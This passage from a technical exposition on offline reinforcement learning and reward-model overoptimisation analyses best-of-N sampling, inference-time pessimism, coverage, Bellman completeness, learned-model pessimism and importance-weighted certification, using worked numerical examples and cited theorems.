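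Suppose that it does, and that β = 0.1. The KL-penalised policy then gives the worthless answer 60 per cent of the time and loses 0.30 compared with always giving a₀. With a chi-squared penalty and the same β, the policy gives the worthless answer 3.5 per cent of the time and loses 0.017. In this single-prompt version, a larger β would cut the KL policy's loss to about 0.08. Huang and colleagues rule out this remedy by adding a second prompt where the best answer is only slightly better than the rest, so that a policy with a large β misses it. For any β, the regret of DPO with the imitation loss is then at least of order 1/ln n with constant probability, compared with 1/√n for χPO.

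The counterexample refutes the claim that the guarantee for Liu and colleagues' original pessimistic problem carries over to the shortcut for any class of models. It relies on ties being broken unfavourably, and it does not affect the original guarantee, which needs no swap. The imitation loss may well help in practice, as the experiments suggest, but for neural networks it is a heuristic.

### Best-of-N sampling

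A developer can also use best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the unchanged language model and returns the one with the highest reward. On the three actions, the method returns C if any draw is C, otherwise B if any draw is B, and A only if every draw is A. The true value is therefore 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.99^N − 0.1 × 0.7^N.

| N | Share of C | Surrogate value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.537 | 0.526 |
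| 6 | 0.06 | 0.599 | 0.565 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.646 | 0.527 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.787 | 0.346 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.200 |

The surrogate value keeps rising as N grows, while the true value peaks at N = 6 and is below the base model's from N = 21 onward. At N = 6, the method beats both penalties. It uses only the ranking of the scores, so the size of C's overestimate does not matter, and six draws can raise C's share to at most six times its original value.

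Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a theorem for a single prompt. With true values between 0 and 1, and up to a constant factor, the regret against a comparator with coverage coefficient C* is at most

C* ln(1/ε)/N + √(N ε²),

provided that N is at least of order C* ln(1/ε). Here ε² is again the ordinary mean squared error under μ. The part that grows with N is easy to derive. An answer a can win only if at least one of the N draws is a, which happens with probability at most N μ(a). The density ratio is therefore at most N, so is the coverage coefficient, and Cauchy-Schwarz does the rest. The part that shrinks reflects the chance that the sample contains nothing as good as what the comparator would give.

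The two parts balance when N is of order (C* ln(1/ε)/ε)^(2/3), and the regret is then of order (C* ε² ln(1/ε))^(1/3). These formulas omit constants, so they are a poor guide to the actual N. With B as comparator, the formula gives about 26, but the true value is 0.508.

How much better could another method do? Huang and colleagues prove that for any base model and any method there is a problem with regret of at least

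¼ √(C* ε²),

where C* can be any number from 16 up to the largest coverage coefficient possible. No amount of computation helps. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Divide the answers into C* groups that the base model produces equally often, and let the reward model give every answer 1/2. In truth, one group is better than that by √C* × ε. The mean squared error is (1/C*) × C* ε² = ε², as required, and the policy that gives only answers from the good group has a coverage coefficient of C*. Nothing the method can see identifies that group, so on average it finds it one time in C* and otherwise loses √C* × ε. The pessimism theorem's upper bound is 2√(C* ε²), so no method can improve on it in the worst case by more than a factor of eight.

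Best-of-N does not reach this limit in general. For every N, there is a problem with good coverage where its regret is of order ε^(2/3) or more, ignoring logarithmic factors, while another method could achieve order ε. With ε = 0.001, these rates are 0.01 and 0.001. For any fixed error, there is also a problem where its regret grows like √(N ε²), so the decline in the table is not specific to the three-action example.

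Best-of-N does much better if the comparator's largest density ratio is small, as well as its coverage coefficient. Its regret is then at most of order √(ε² ln(1/ε)) times the square root of that ratio, with N equal to the ratio times ln(1/ε), again up to constants. For a policy that always chooses B, the ratio and the coefficient are both 3.45. The formula then gives an N of about 9, where the true value is 0.561, close to the peak.

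### Pessimism at the time of answering

The trouble with N is that it does two jobs. A larger N finds better answers and also removes the only protection against the reward model's mistakes. Huang and colleagues separate the jobs with an algorithm that they call inference-time pessimism, which imitates the chi-squared policy without any training:

1. Draw N answers from the base model and score them.
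2. Find the threshold λ for which the average of max{0, (score − λ)/β} over the sample is 1.
3. Go through a sample of answers in order, accept each with a probability proportional to max{0, (score − λ)/β}, and return the first one accepted. If none is accepted, return one further draw.

For any fixed β and every N above roughly 1/β times a logarithm, the regret is at most of order √(C* ε²) + β C* + ε²/β. Choosing β = ε/√C* reduces this to √(C* ε²), which matches the impossibility result up to a constant. On the three actions with β = 0.03, the pessimistic algorithm needs about 16 draws on average before it accepts one, and its true value is 0.541, compared with 0.540 for best-of-16. When 1,000 draws are allowed, best-of-N always selects action C, while the pessimistic algorithm's true value is still 0.541.

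Imitating a KL-penalised policy in the same way would take on the order of e^(1/β) draws. For β = 0.05 that is nearly 500 million, compared with a few dozen for the chi-squared policy. Some sampling is unavoidable, because Huang and colleagues prove that a method with fewer than about 1/ε draws can have regret of order 1/N on some problems. Choosing β is the harder practical problem, because its best value depends on C* and ε, which are both unknown for a new prompt.

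Their experiments used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder competition problems (MATH), and college mathematics and chemistry questions (from MMLU). They generated about 20,000 answers per question from several small open models and scored them with four open reward models. Best-of-N and the pessimistic algorithm each had a budget of 8,192 answers, and the pessimistic algorithm used the β that was best in hindsight. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on GSM8K relative to the base model, with the pessimistic algorithm's figure first.

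| Base model | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +0.9 / −5.6 | +5.6 / +4.1 | +12.0 / +12.1 | +12.4 / +13.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | +0.3 / −3.1 | +1.3 / +1.2 | +5.4 / +5.7 | +4.8 / +5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | +4.2 / −12.1 | +25.4 / +22.5 | +57.3 / +58.3 | +53.2 / +63.7 |
| Llama-3-3B | +5.2 / −4.4 | +14.4 / +11.5 | +27.5 / +27.4 | +29.7 / +30.5 |

With OASST, the smallest reward model at 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-N with 8,192 draws did worse than a single draw for every base model, and pessimism prevented this. With the two largest reward models, best-of-N did as well as pessimism or better, and beat it by more than 10 points for Mistral-7B with ArmoRM. The results on MATH were similar. With OASST, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell by 20 per cent under best-of-N and rose by 10 per cent under pessimism. With Llama-RM, it more than doubled under both methods. On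 MMLU, the standard errors are mostly too large to tell the methods apart.

Choosing β in hindsight favours the pessimistic algorithm. When Huang and colleagues also tuned N, the algorithm performed about as well as best-of-N. They think this is because each answer to these questions is either right or wrong. The best policy then samples correct answers in proportion to their probability under the base model, so its largest density ratio equals its coverage coefficient. Best-of-N is nearly optimal in that case. They expect a larger difference on finer measures, such as whether a whole proof is correct, but did not test this.

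### Coverage and reward error in real models

Right-or-wrong tasks also make coverage easy to measure. If the base model answers a question correctly with probability p, the policy that always answers correctly has C* = 1/p. The coefficient is 2 when the base model is right half the time and 10,000 when it is right once in 10,000 attempts. An analyst with an automatic checker can estimate p by sampling many answers.

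The evidence on coverage is fairly favourable for mathematics and programming. Huang and colleagues cite 2024 work on repeated sampling as evidence that standard language models cover good answers to common tasks well. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts the base models solved as many problems or more. The base models in that study therefore already covered most of what training made common. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer a theoretical reason in *The Coverage Principle*, where they prove that ordinary next-token training can give a model good coverage sooner than its average prediction loss would suggest.

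For tasks without a checker, nobody can estimate p this way, and coverage of particular answers can be very poor. Suppose a comparator differs from the base model so slightly that the coverage coefficient for each token (a word or part of a word) is 1.01. If the tokens are independent, the coefficient for an answer of 1,000 tokens is 1.01^1,000, or about 21,000. A few hard prompts can also make the average coefficient large. If one prompt in a thousand has p equal to one in a million, the average coefficient of the policy that is always right exceeds 1,000. The guarantees hold for any comparator, however, so the analyst can choose one that copies the base model on the hardest prompts and is right on the others.

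Good coverage still leaves the reward model's error. On a right-or-wrong question, the pessimistic bound guarantees an accuracy of at least 1 − 2ε/√p. This exceeds the base model's own accuracy only if

ε² < p(1 − p)²/4.

A reward model that gave every answer the same score, p, would have a mean squared error of p(1 − p). Certifying any improvement requires an error below (1 − p)/4 of that figure, so the reward model must account for at least three quarters of the variation between right and wrong answers, and for seven eighths of it when p is one half. Reward models that fall short of this may still be very useful. In one GSM8K question that Huang and colleagues examined, the highest ArmoRM score of any wrong answer was below the highest score of a right one, so best-of-N would succeed with a large enough N whatever the average error. A bound based on ε does not reflect how favourably the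 errors are arranged, and an analyst without a checker would not know that they were.

Developers can address poor coverage directly by collecting new comparisons of the current policy's own answers. If half of the comparisons come from μ and half from the current policy π̂, no answer is more than twice as common under π̂ as in the combined data, so C(π̂) is at most 2. In the three-action example, a policy that always chose action C would supply half of the new data, and an error of 0.70 there would raise the mean squared error from 0.005 to about 0.25. Refitting the reward model would then correct the error, unless the people who compare the answers also overrate action C. The next round of optimisation may exploit a different error, so developers have to repeat the process. Huang and colleagues write in the χPO paper that these online methods reduce overoptimisation, but that collecting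 the feedback is costly and often impractical.

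## Decisions over many steps

A doctor who adjusts a dose every week makes a series of decisions, and each dose changes the condition in which the patient returns. Theorists model such problems as a Markov decision process. At each step the process is in some state s, the policy chooses an action a, and a reward r(s, a) follows. The next state is s′ with probability P(s′|s, a), which depends on the current state and action but not on anything earlier. A reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ times its amount, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The true objective is the expected discounted total,

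J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, no policy's value can exceed V_max = R_max/(1 − γ). With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, V_max is 10. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter.

The occupancy of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends on each pair of state and action,

d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ × (probability that π is in state s and takes action a at step t).

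These shares add up to 1, and J(π) = Σ d_π(s, a) r(s, a)/(1 − γ). A sequential problem therefore resembles a single decision in which the policy draws state-action pairs with probabilities d_π. The data distribution μ is now the distribution of these pairs in the records, and C(π) is the average of d_π/μ under d_π. In the sequential problem, however, the analyst knows π but not d_π, because d_π depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

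### Weighting whole trajectories

One method estimates J(π) without using the transition probabilities. For each step of a recorded trajectory, the analyst divides the new policy's probability of the action taken by the old policy's, then multiplies these ratios to get a weight for the trajectory. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel. Multiplying each trajectory's total reward by its weight and averaging over the trajectories gives an unbiased estimate of J(π).

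The weights grow exponentially with the number of steps. Jiang and Xie give the example of a process with a single state and two actions, where the old policy chooses at random and the new one always takes the same action. The ratio is 2 at each step where the old policy took that action, so over 20 steps a trajectory that matches the new policy throughout has a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million. Every other trajectory has a weight of zero. With 10,000 trajectories, there is a 99 per cent chance that none matches, in which case the estimate is zero. If exactly one matches, the estimate is about 105 times that trajectory's total reward.

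Yet half of all recorded steps show this action, so the records contain plenty of information about it. The ratio d_π/μ stays at 2 however long the process runs. Weighting trajectories wastes this information because it treats every sequence of actions as a separate case, even though all the sequences pass through the same state.

The saving depends on different sequences of actions leading to the same states. If each sequence led to its own state, as in a branching tree, the ratio for the final state would also be about a million. No dataset can cover every policy well in a tree with two branches at each of 20 steps, because there are just over a million paths and some path must have at most a millionth of the final-step records. Guarantees that need coverage of only one good policy therefore matter even more for decisions over many steps than for single decisions.

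### From Bellman errors to a bound

Let Q_π(s, a) be the expected discounted total from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q_π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q_π(s′, π)],

where Q_π(s′, π) is the average of Q_π over the actions that π takes in s′. The analyst fits a function f in place of Q_π, and the surrogate value Ĵ(π) is the average of f(s₀, π) over starting states s₀. The Bellman error of f is the amount by which f violates the equation,

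e(s, a) = f(s, a) − r(s, a) − γ E[f(s′, π)].

To relate this to J(π), take the average Bellman error at step t under π, multiply it by γᵗ and add up over all steps. The next-state term at each step cancels the f term at the following step. Only the initial value of f and the rewards remain, so

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = Σ γᵗ E[e(sₜ, aₜ)] = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d_π(s, a) e(s, a).

This telescoping identity is exact for any bounded f. It turns an error about the whole future into an average of one-step errors, which we can study using records of single transitions. Cauchy-Schwarz then moves the average from d_π to μ and introduces a factor of √C(π), as it did for single decisions.

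The remaining step is to limit the root mean squared Bellman error under μ. For a finite class F that satisfies a condition explained below, Jiang and Xie give a limit of order V_max √(ln(|F|/δ)/n) for n recorded transitions. Together these steps give, up to a constant,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ V_max/(1 − γ) × √(C(π) ln(|F|/δ)/n).

Suppose γ = 0.9, V_max = 10, C(π) = 4, |F| is a million and δ = 0.05. Without the constant, the error is about 0.8 with a million transitions and 8 with ten thousand. Values run from 0 to 10, so the smaller dataset gives almost no guarantee. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, the same formula without the horizon factors gives 0.008 with a million records. The error over many steps is about a hundred times larger because the range of values is ten times wider and errors add up over about ten steps. With γ = 0.99, the error at a million transitions is 82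 on a scale of 0 to 100.

Searching over policies also weakens the guarantee more than it did for single decisions. The target for f, r + γf(s′, π), depends on the policy, so the union bound has to cover the policies as well as the functions. With a million candidate policies, the error of 0.8 rises to about 1.1.

The confidence-set form of pessimism also applies to decisions over many steps. Each policy's set keeps the functions whose estimated Bellman error is small. The regret bound has the same form, with the comparator's coverage coefficient in place of C(π).

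### Bellman completeness

Over many steps, the analyst may fail to find Q_π even with unlimited data and an F that contains it exactly. Realizability was enough for single decisions, where least squares would find a good approximation to the true objective if F contained it.

The squared Bellman error contains an average over next states inside the square, but each record contains only one next state. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to a good state, which pays 1, or a bad one, which pays 0, and the process then ends. Ignoring discounting, the true values are 0.5 for the starting state, 1 for the good state and 0 for the bad one. If half of the records come from the starting state and a quarter from each of the others, the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, averaged over the records, is 0.125 for the true values but 0.0625 for the wrong values 0.5,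 0.75 and 0.25. The wrong values give a smaller error because they make the next state's value less variable. In ordinary regression, the noise is the same for every candidate function, so it does not affect which one is chosen.

Two independent next states for each pair would remove the bias, but only a simulator can supply them on demand. Jiang and Xie describe an alternative, which is to estimate the noise and subtract it. The analyst chooses a second function g from F that best predicts r + γf(s′, π), and uses g's remaining error as the estimate of the noise. This works if F contains the function r + γE[f(s′, π)] for every f in F, a condition called Bellman completeness. If the condition fails, g's error exceeds the noise, the subtraction removes too much, and a wrong function can appear to satisfy the Bellman equation.

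A more familiar algorithm, fitted Q-evaluation, repeatedly fits a new function to the targets r + γf(s′, π) computed from the last one. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in 1996 that it can diverge. In a simple version of their example, all rewards are zero, one state leads to another, and the latter leads back to itself. The surrogate assigns the values w and 2w to the two states, so w = 0 is exactly right. With equal numbers of records from each, least squares changes w to

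(2γw + 4γw)/(1 + 4) = 1.2γw.

For γ = 0.9, each round multiplies w by 1.08, so after 100 rounds w is about 2,200 times its starting value. This happens because the class cannot represent the target. When w = 1, the target is 1.8 in both states, but no choice of w gives the two states the same nonzero value. Poor coverage does not explain the growth, since C(π) is only 1.64 for a process that starts in the leading state. If the analyst gives each state its own value, the class is complete and the error is multiplied by 0.9 in each round.

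A richer class can be less complete, because each added function brings a new target that the class must also contain. In this example, the class that contains only the zero function is complete, but adding the functions with other values of w makes it incomplete. Completeness holds for linear functions if rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the same known features, but with a neural network the analyst can seldom establish it.

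### Learned models and the simulation lemma

The analyst can instead learn the transition probabilities, build a simulator from them and evaluate policies in it. Let P̂ be the learned model and Ĵ(π) the value of π when transitions follow P̂. To keep the algebra short, assume the rewards are known.

Let V̂(s′) be the value of state s′ under π in the learned model. The policy's value function in that model satisfies the model's own Bellman equation exactly, so its Bellman error in the real process is

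γ Σ [P̂(s′|s, a) − P(s′|s, a)] V̂(s′).

Since V̂ lies between 0 and V_max, this is at most γV_max times the total variation distance between the two next-state distributions. The telescoping identity then gives the simulation lemma,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ γR_max/(1 − γ)² × (average total variation distance under d_π).

The horizon factor is squared because an error can occur at any step and affect all the rewards that follow. Suppose a machine yields a reward of 1 per step when run fast, but has a 1 per cent chance at each step of breaking down and yielding nothing from then on. The learned model is right except that it omits breakdowns. With γ = 0.9, the model predicts a value of 10 and the true value is 9.17. The simulation lemma gives exactly this gap, so its bound cannot be improved in general. With γ = 0.99, the model predicts 100 and the true value is about 50.

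If running the machine slowly gives a reward of 0.95 per step without risk, its value is 9.5 when γ = 0.9 and 95 when γ = 0.99. The slow policy is better in both cases, but optimisation inside the model produces the fast one. Dann and colleagues warn about this kind of failure, in which a simulator predicts nearly every transition well but is wrong about one that a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. Such a model can easily arise by accident, since 100 records of running fast have a 37 per cent chance of containing no breakdown.

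Cauchy-Schwarz again bounds the average under d_π in terms of an average under μ. If the true transition probabilities belong to a finite class M, the model that makes the recorded transitions most likely has a mean squared total variation distance from them of order ln(|M|/δ)/n under μ. The final bound has the same order as the value-function bound, with |M| in place of |F|. It does not require Bellman completeness. The fitted model does not depend on the policy, so the bound does not require a union bound over policies either.

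Learning a transition model requires a stronger form of realizability than learning a value function. The model class must contain the true transition probabilities, which describe everything that may happen next, including details that don't affect reward, whereas a value function describes only expected total reward.

### Pessimism about the model

*Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) applies the confidence-set method to learned models. The set contains every model in M whose squared total variation distance from the maximum-likelihood model, averaged over the recorded states and actions, is at most of order ln(|M|/δ)/n.

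With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant, the regret against every comparator π* at once is at most

1/(1 − γ)² × √(C† ln(|M|/δ)/n).

Here rewards lie between 0 and 1. The squared total variation distance between a model and the truth can be averaged under the comparator's occupancy or under μ, and C† is the largest ratio of the first average to the second over all models in M. The proof is the usual one for pessimism and bounds the error at the comparator with the simulation lemma. The comparator may base its actions on the whole history, which helps when the data cover a complicated good policy but not the best simple one.

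C† never exceeds the largest density ratio and can be much smaller. Suppose the state consists of 20 independent variables, each of which depends only on its own last value and the action, and the comparator makes one value of each variable twice as common as in the data. The largest density ratio for the full state is then about a million. For processes of this kind, Uehara and Sun replace it with the largest ratio for a single variable, which is 2 in this example.

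In the machine example, a pessimistic analyst considers every breakdown rate that the records do not rule out. With γ = 0.9, running fast beats running slowly only if the rate is below 0.58 per cent. Ruling out higher rates with 95 per cent confidence takes about 510 records of running fast without a breakdown. With γ = 0.99 it takes about 5,600. Since the true rate is 1 per cent, that many records without a breakdown are very unlikely, and the analyst will almost always choose to run the machine slowly.

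Searching for the worst model in a large class is hard, so the early practical methods used simpler forms of pessimism. In MOPO, which Yu and colleagues published in 2020, the analyst lowers the rewards in the simulator wherever the model may be wrong. The simulation lemma also holds with the occupancy of π in the learned model instead of the real process, and the analyst can compute that occupancy by simulation. If u(s, a) is at least the total variation distance at each state and action, the policy's value in the simulator with rewards

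r(s, a) − γV_max u(s, a)

is therefore a certificate. For the fast machine with γ = 0.9 and u = 0.01, the reward falls from 1 to 0.91 and the certificate is 9.1, just below the true value of 9.17. With γ = 0.99, the reward falls to 0.01 and the certificate is 1, although the true value is about 50.

MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published in the same year, divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. In its simulator, any unknown pair leads to a permanent halt with a low reward, so optimisation avoids policies that often reach such pairs. Both methods estimate the model's reliability with an ensemble of neural networks. MOPO uses the spread that the networks predict, and MOReL uses the disagreement between their predictions. Neither quantity is guaranteed to exceed the model's true error, so the certificate does not apply to the practical algorithms.

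When there are few enough states to count the transitions from each, pessimism can also work without discounting. Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025), in *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL*, study the long-run average reward, for which a bound containing 1/(1 − γ) would be infinite. Their regret bound is of order √(S × span/m), up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and m is an effective sample size. The span measures how much the starting state affects the comparator's total reward, beyond its long-run average, so the bound is small for an easily controlled process even though the process never ends.

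This bound needs records from states that the comparator passes through early on and never visits again. Suppose one of two doors leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step for ever, and the other to a room that gives no reward and has no exit. A policy that takes the right door spends all but its first step in the good room, so records from that room alone match its long-run behaviour perfectly, but they do not show which door to take. Zurek and colleagues prove that covering long-run behaviour is not enough in general, however large the dataset. They also prove that a limited number of records from the early states is enough, and that this number need not grow as the target regret shrinks.

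### Small steps from an old policy

Another surrogate uses the value function of the policy that produced the data. The advantage A_π(s, a) is the amount by which taking action a in state s, and then following the old policy π, beats following π from the start. Adding up the old policy's advantages along the path of a new policy π′, with the same cancellation as before, gives the performance-difference lemma of Kakade and Langford (2002),

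J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d_π′(s) Σ π′(a|s) A_π(s, a),

where d_π′(s) is the share of time that π′ spends in state s. The analyst does not know d_π′, so the surrogate uses d_π instead, which the records show directly. Only the action probabilities then need weighting, and each weight covers one step instead of a whole trajectory.

The surrogate is wrong to the extent that the new policy visits different states. Let α be the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the two policies' action probabilities, and let A_max be the largest advantage in absolute size. The two policies can choose different actions with probability at most α per step, so their paths have separated after t steps with probability at most tα. The discounted average of tα is γα/(1 − γ), which limits the total variation distance between d_π′ and d_π. The new policy's average advantage in any state is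 at most 2αA_max, because the old policy's average advantage is zero. Combining these limits gives

J(π′) ≥ (surrogate value of π′) − 4γα²A_max/(1 − γ)².

Kakade and Langford proved a bound of this kind for mixtures of an old policy and a new one. Schulman and colleagues extended it to arbitrary policies in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015). A trust region is the set of policies close enough to the old one for the surrogate to be reliable.

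The error grows with α² and the possible gain only with α, so a small enough step in a good direction is certain to improve the policy. With γ = 0.9 and A_max = 1, the allowance for error is 360α² and the surrogate can predict a gain of at most 20α. No step with α above 5.6 per cent can therefore be certified as an improvement, and the largest certified gain is 0.28 on a scale of 0 to 10. With γ = 0.99, α has to be below about 0.5 per cent and the largest certified gain is 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 100. Schulman and colleagues found that the steps the theory allows are too small to be practical, and their algorithm takes larger ones within a limit on the average KL divergence.

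These algorithms collect new data after every step, so they can make many small improvements. An analyst with a fixed dataset can take one such step, after which the recorded states no longer match those the current policy visits. The bound also assumes correct rewards and advantages, so it does not conflict with Laidlaw and colleagues' impossibility result for penalties on action probabilities, which concerned a surrogate reward that was only correlated with the true one.

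### When the optimal value function is not enough

Many practical methods try to learn Q*, the value function of the best policy, and never evaluate other policies. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that three conditions together are not enough for a guarantee: a function class that contains Q*, Bellman completeness for that class, and data that cover the best policy.

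The construction has three steps. At the start, the policy chooses between actions u and v. One action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ and leads to a "safe" room. The other gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and leads to a "risky" room. Before reaching either room, the process passes through an intermediate state, drawn at random from a large group of states that all lead to that room. The final rewards are as follows.

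| Final room | Familiar action | Two unfamiliar actions |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | One pays 0, the other −2 |
| Risky | 0 | One pays 1, the other −2 |

The data contain u and v equally often, but in the final rooms they contain only the familiar action. The best policy goes to the safe room and takes the familiar action, so the data cover it with a coefficient of 2. Each room is worth 1 when the policy takes the right action there, so every intermediate state is also worth 1 under Q*. A class of only four functions contains Q* for every version of the problem and is Bellman complete.

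The analyst must find out whether u or v leads to the safe room. Choosing wrongly gives a regret of 1 + Δ, because the records don't show which unfamiliar action gives a reward of 1 in the risky room, and guessing between them is worse on average than taking the familiar action. The analyst can compare the immediate rewards of u and v, which requires about 1/Δ² records, or find the same intermediate state in two records, one that shows which action led to it and one that shows which room follows. If the groups are large, such a match is unlikely until the number of records approaches the square root of the number of states. With Δ = 0.001 and a trillion intermediate states, both methods require about a million records. With far fewer, the analyst can do little better than guess, and the expected regret is about 1/2.

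Normally, confusing two actions whose values differ by Δ lowers the return by only Δ. Here the loss can be larger, because Q* measures the value of the wrong first action followed by perfect actions, and the policy cannot learn those later actions from the records. Records of whole trajectories would solve this version of the problem, because each would show which room the first action led to. Liu and colleagues give a longer construction for whole-trajectory data, in which the number of trajectories needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

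The result is compatible with the pessimistic guarantees above because those assume richer classes. The policy that always takes the familiar action has a value of 1 in intermediate states that lead to the safe room and 0 in the others. A class that contained that policy's value function for every version of the problem would need one function for every way of dividing the intermediate states into two equal groups. The logarithm of the number of these divisions is proportional to the number of states, as is the logarithm of the number of possible transition models, so a bound containing ln|F| or ln|M| is large.

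The table compares this result with others that Liu and colleagues review. "Yes" means the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the relevant quantities.

| The class contains | The data cover | Further condition | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value functions of all policies | All policies | None | No |
| Q* | All policies | Bellman completeness | Yes |
| Value functions of all policies | Comparator | Bellman completeness | Yes |
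| Q* | Best policy | Bellman completeness | No in general, yes for linear classes |
| Q* and the best policy's density ratio | Best policy | Large gap between actions | Yes |
| True transition model | Comparator | None | Yes |

The top row is a 2021 theorem by Foster and colleagues, which shows that realizability can be insufficient for a guarantee even when the class and the coverage are both as favourable as one could reasonably ask.

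### Extra structure that restores a guarantee

Liu and colleagues divide the regret into a part due to error in estimating Q* and a part due to the difficulty of choosing a policy that does well under every value function still consistent with the data. In the two-room construction, the analyst fails because of the second difficulty, since only four value functions are possible from the outset.

The rule for choosing an action also matters, because acting on the more pessimistic value function can risk a larger loss than choosing the action with the highest worst-case value. Suppose there is one state with two actions, x and y, and two possible value functions. Under the first, x is worth 1 and y is worth 0. Under the second, x is worth 0.49 and y is worth 0.51. Many methods based on Q* select the function whose best value is lowest and then take its best action. Here they select the second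 function and take y, which loses 1 if the first function is correct. Choosing the action with the highest worst-case value gives x, which loses at most 0.02.

The choice is manageable if every state has a gap in value between the best action and the next best. For a process with H steps and a gap of Δ in the selected value function, the regret is at most H/Δ times the largest Bellman error that any function still consistent with the data has on average under the best policy. With ten steps and a gap of 0.1, the factor is 100. The example of the two rooms shows that some dependence on the gap is unavoidable. With continuous actions, the next best action can be arbitrarily close to the best, so Liu and colleagues replace the gap with a condition on how fast the value falls as the action moves away from the best one.

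Another remedy is to add a penalty to the objective for departing from a reference policy. The best policy then changes smoothly with the value function, so a small error in Q* can no longer reverse the choice completely. Liu and colleagues prove that the regret on the penalised objective shrinks as √(C/n), where C is the best penalised policy's coverage coefficient. But the constants are so large that, for a KL penalty with a weight of 1 and ten steps, their bound multiplies the estimation error by more than 120,000.

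Both remedies still need a way to limit the estimation error, such as Bellman completeness or a function class that contains the best policy's density ratio. Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, use such a class to search for an occupancy directly. They look for the ratio w = d/μ that gives the highest reward, while requiring the time spent in each state to match the flow into it from the starting distribution and from other states. A second class of functions, which act as value functions, enforces this condition. They also subtract a penalty on w, which is a chi-squared penalty on occupancies if it is proportional to w².

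The guarantee needs coverage only of the best penalised policy, and each class has to include one particular function. The second condition is much weaker than Bellman completeness, which concerns every function in a class. But for a fixed penalty the regret bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. Zhan and colleagues also give a counterexample in which the same method fails without the penalty.

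## Certifying a finished policy, including where there is no data

After choosing a policy, the analyst can certify it without any assumption about the surrogate by using fresh records, meaning records that were used neither to train the surrogate nor to search for a policy. These records still come from the old policy, so actions occur in the proportions of μ and the analyst has to reweight the records. If the recorded outcome differs from the true objective, the certificate applies only to the recorded outcome.

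### The importance-weighted estimate

Each record contains an action aᵢ and an outcome yᵢ. The analyst multiplies each outcome by the weight π(aᵢ)/μ(aᵢ) and averages the products. The expected result is

Σ μ(a) [π(a)/μ(a)] J(a) = Σ π(a) J(a) = J(π),

as long as μ(a) is positive for every action that π takes. The surrogate does not appear in this calculation, so its errors cannot bias the estimate. But the analyst must know μ.

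Suppose there are 1,000 fresh yes-or-no outcomes, coded as 1 and 0. A succeeds in 350 of 700 records, B in 174 of 290 and C in 2 of 10. For a policy that always chooses B, the weight is 1/0.29 ≈ 3.45 on records of B and zero on the rest, so the estimate is 0.60. The weighted outcomes lie between 0 and 3.45, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95 per cent lower confidence limit of

0.60 − 3.45 × √(ln 20/2,000) ≈ 0.60 − 0.13 = 0.47.

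A normal approximation uses the standard deviation of the weighted outcomes, 1.31. The standard error is 0.041, and the limit is 0.60 − 1.645 × 0.041 ≈ 0.53. This limit is higher but only approximately valid, and the approximation can be poor when a few records have very large weights.

For C, the weight is 100, the estimate is 0.20 and the standard error is 0.14, so the surrogate's value of 0.90 is about five standard errors too high. Ten records are too few for the normal approximation to be accurate, but an exact calculation supports the same conclusion. If C's true value were 0.90, the chance of two or fewer successes in ten would be about 1 in 2.7 million.

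The old policy is much easier to certify because all its weights are 1. Its average is 0.526 and its Hoeffding lower limit is 0.487, higher than B's limit of 0.467 even though B is the better choice. An analyst who wants to know whether B is an improvement should estimate the difference directly, using π/μ − 1 as the weight. The estimated gain is 0.074. Its lower limit is 0.013 by the normal approximation, which suggests a small improvement, but −0.06 by Hoeffding's inequality.

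### Sharper limits and what they cost

Hoeffding's margin is proportional to R, the largest weight. Jiang and Xie point out that Bernstein's inequality gives a smaller margin here. The mean square of the weights is the coverage coefficient, which never exceeds R, so the main part of Bernstein's margin grows only as √R. Reducing the margin for C to 0.1 takes about 1.5 million records with Hoeffding's inequality and about 62,000 with Bernstein's.

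The true variance is usually unknown. The empirical Bernstein inequality uses the sample standard deviation, s, and has a margin of

s√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 7R ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The second term accounts for error in estimating the variance, and it can be large when a single record has a very large weight. The analyst can reduce it by clipping, which means replacing every weighted outcome above some level c with c. The formula then uses c in place of R. If outcomes are never negative, clipping can only lower the average, so the result is still a valid lower limit. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) derives a limit of this kind for policies that nobody has yet run. Its method chooses c using one twentieth of the records and computes the limit from the rest, because choosing c to suit the records used to compute the limit would invalidate the guarantee.

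A doubly robust estimate uses the surrogate to reduce the noise. It starts from the surrogate's value for the policy and adds a weighted average of the surrogate's errors on the fresh records:

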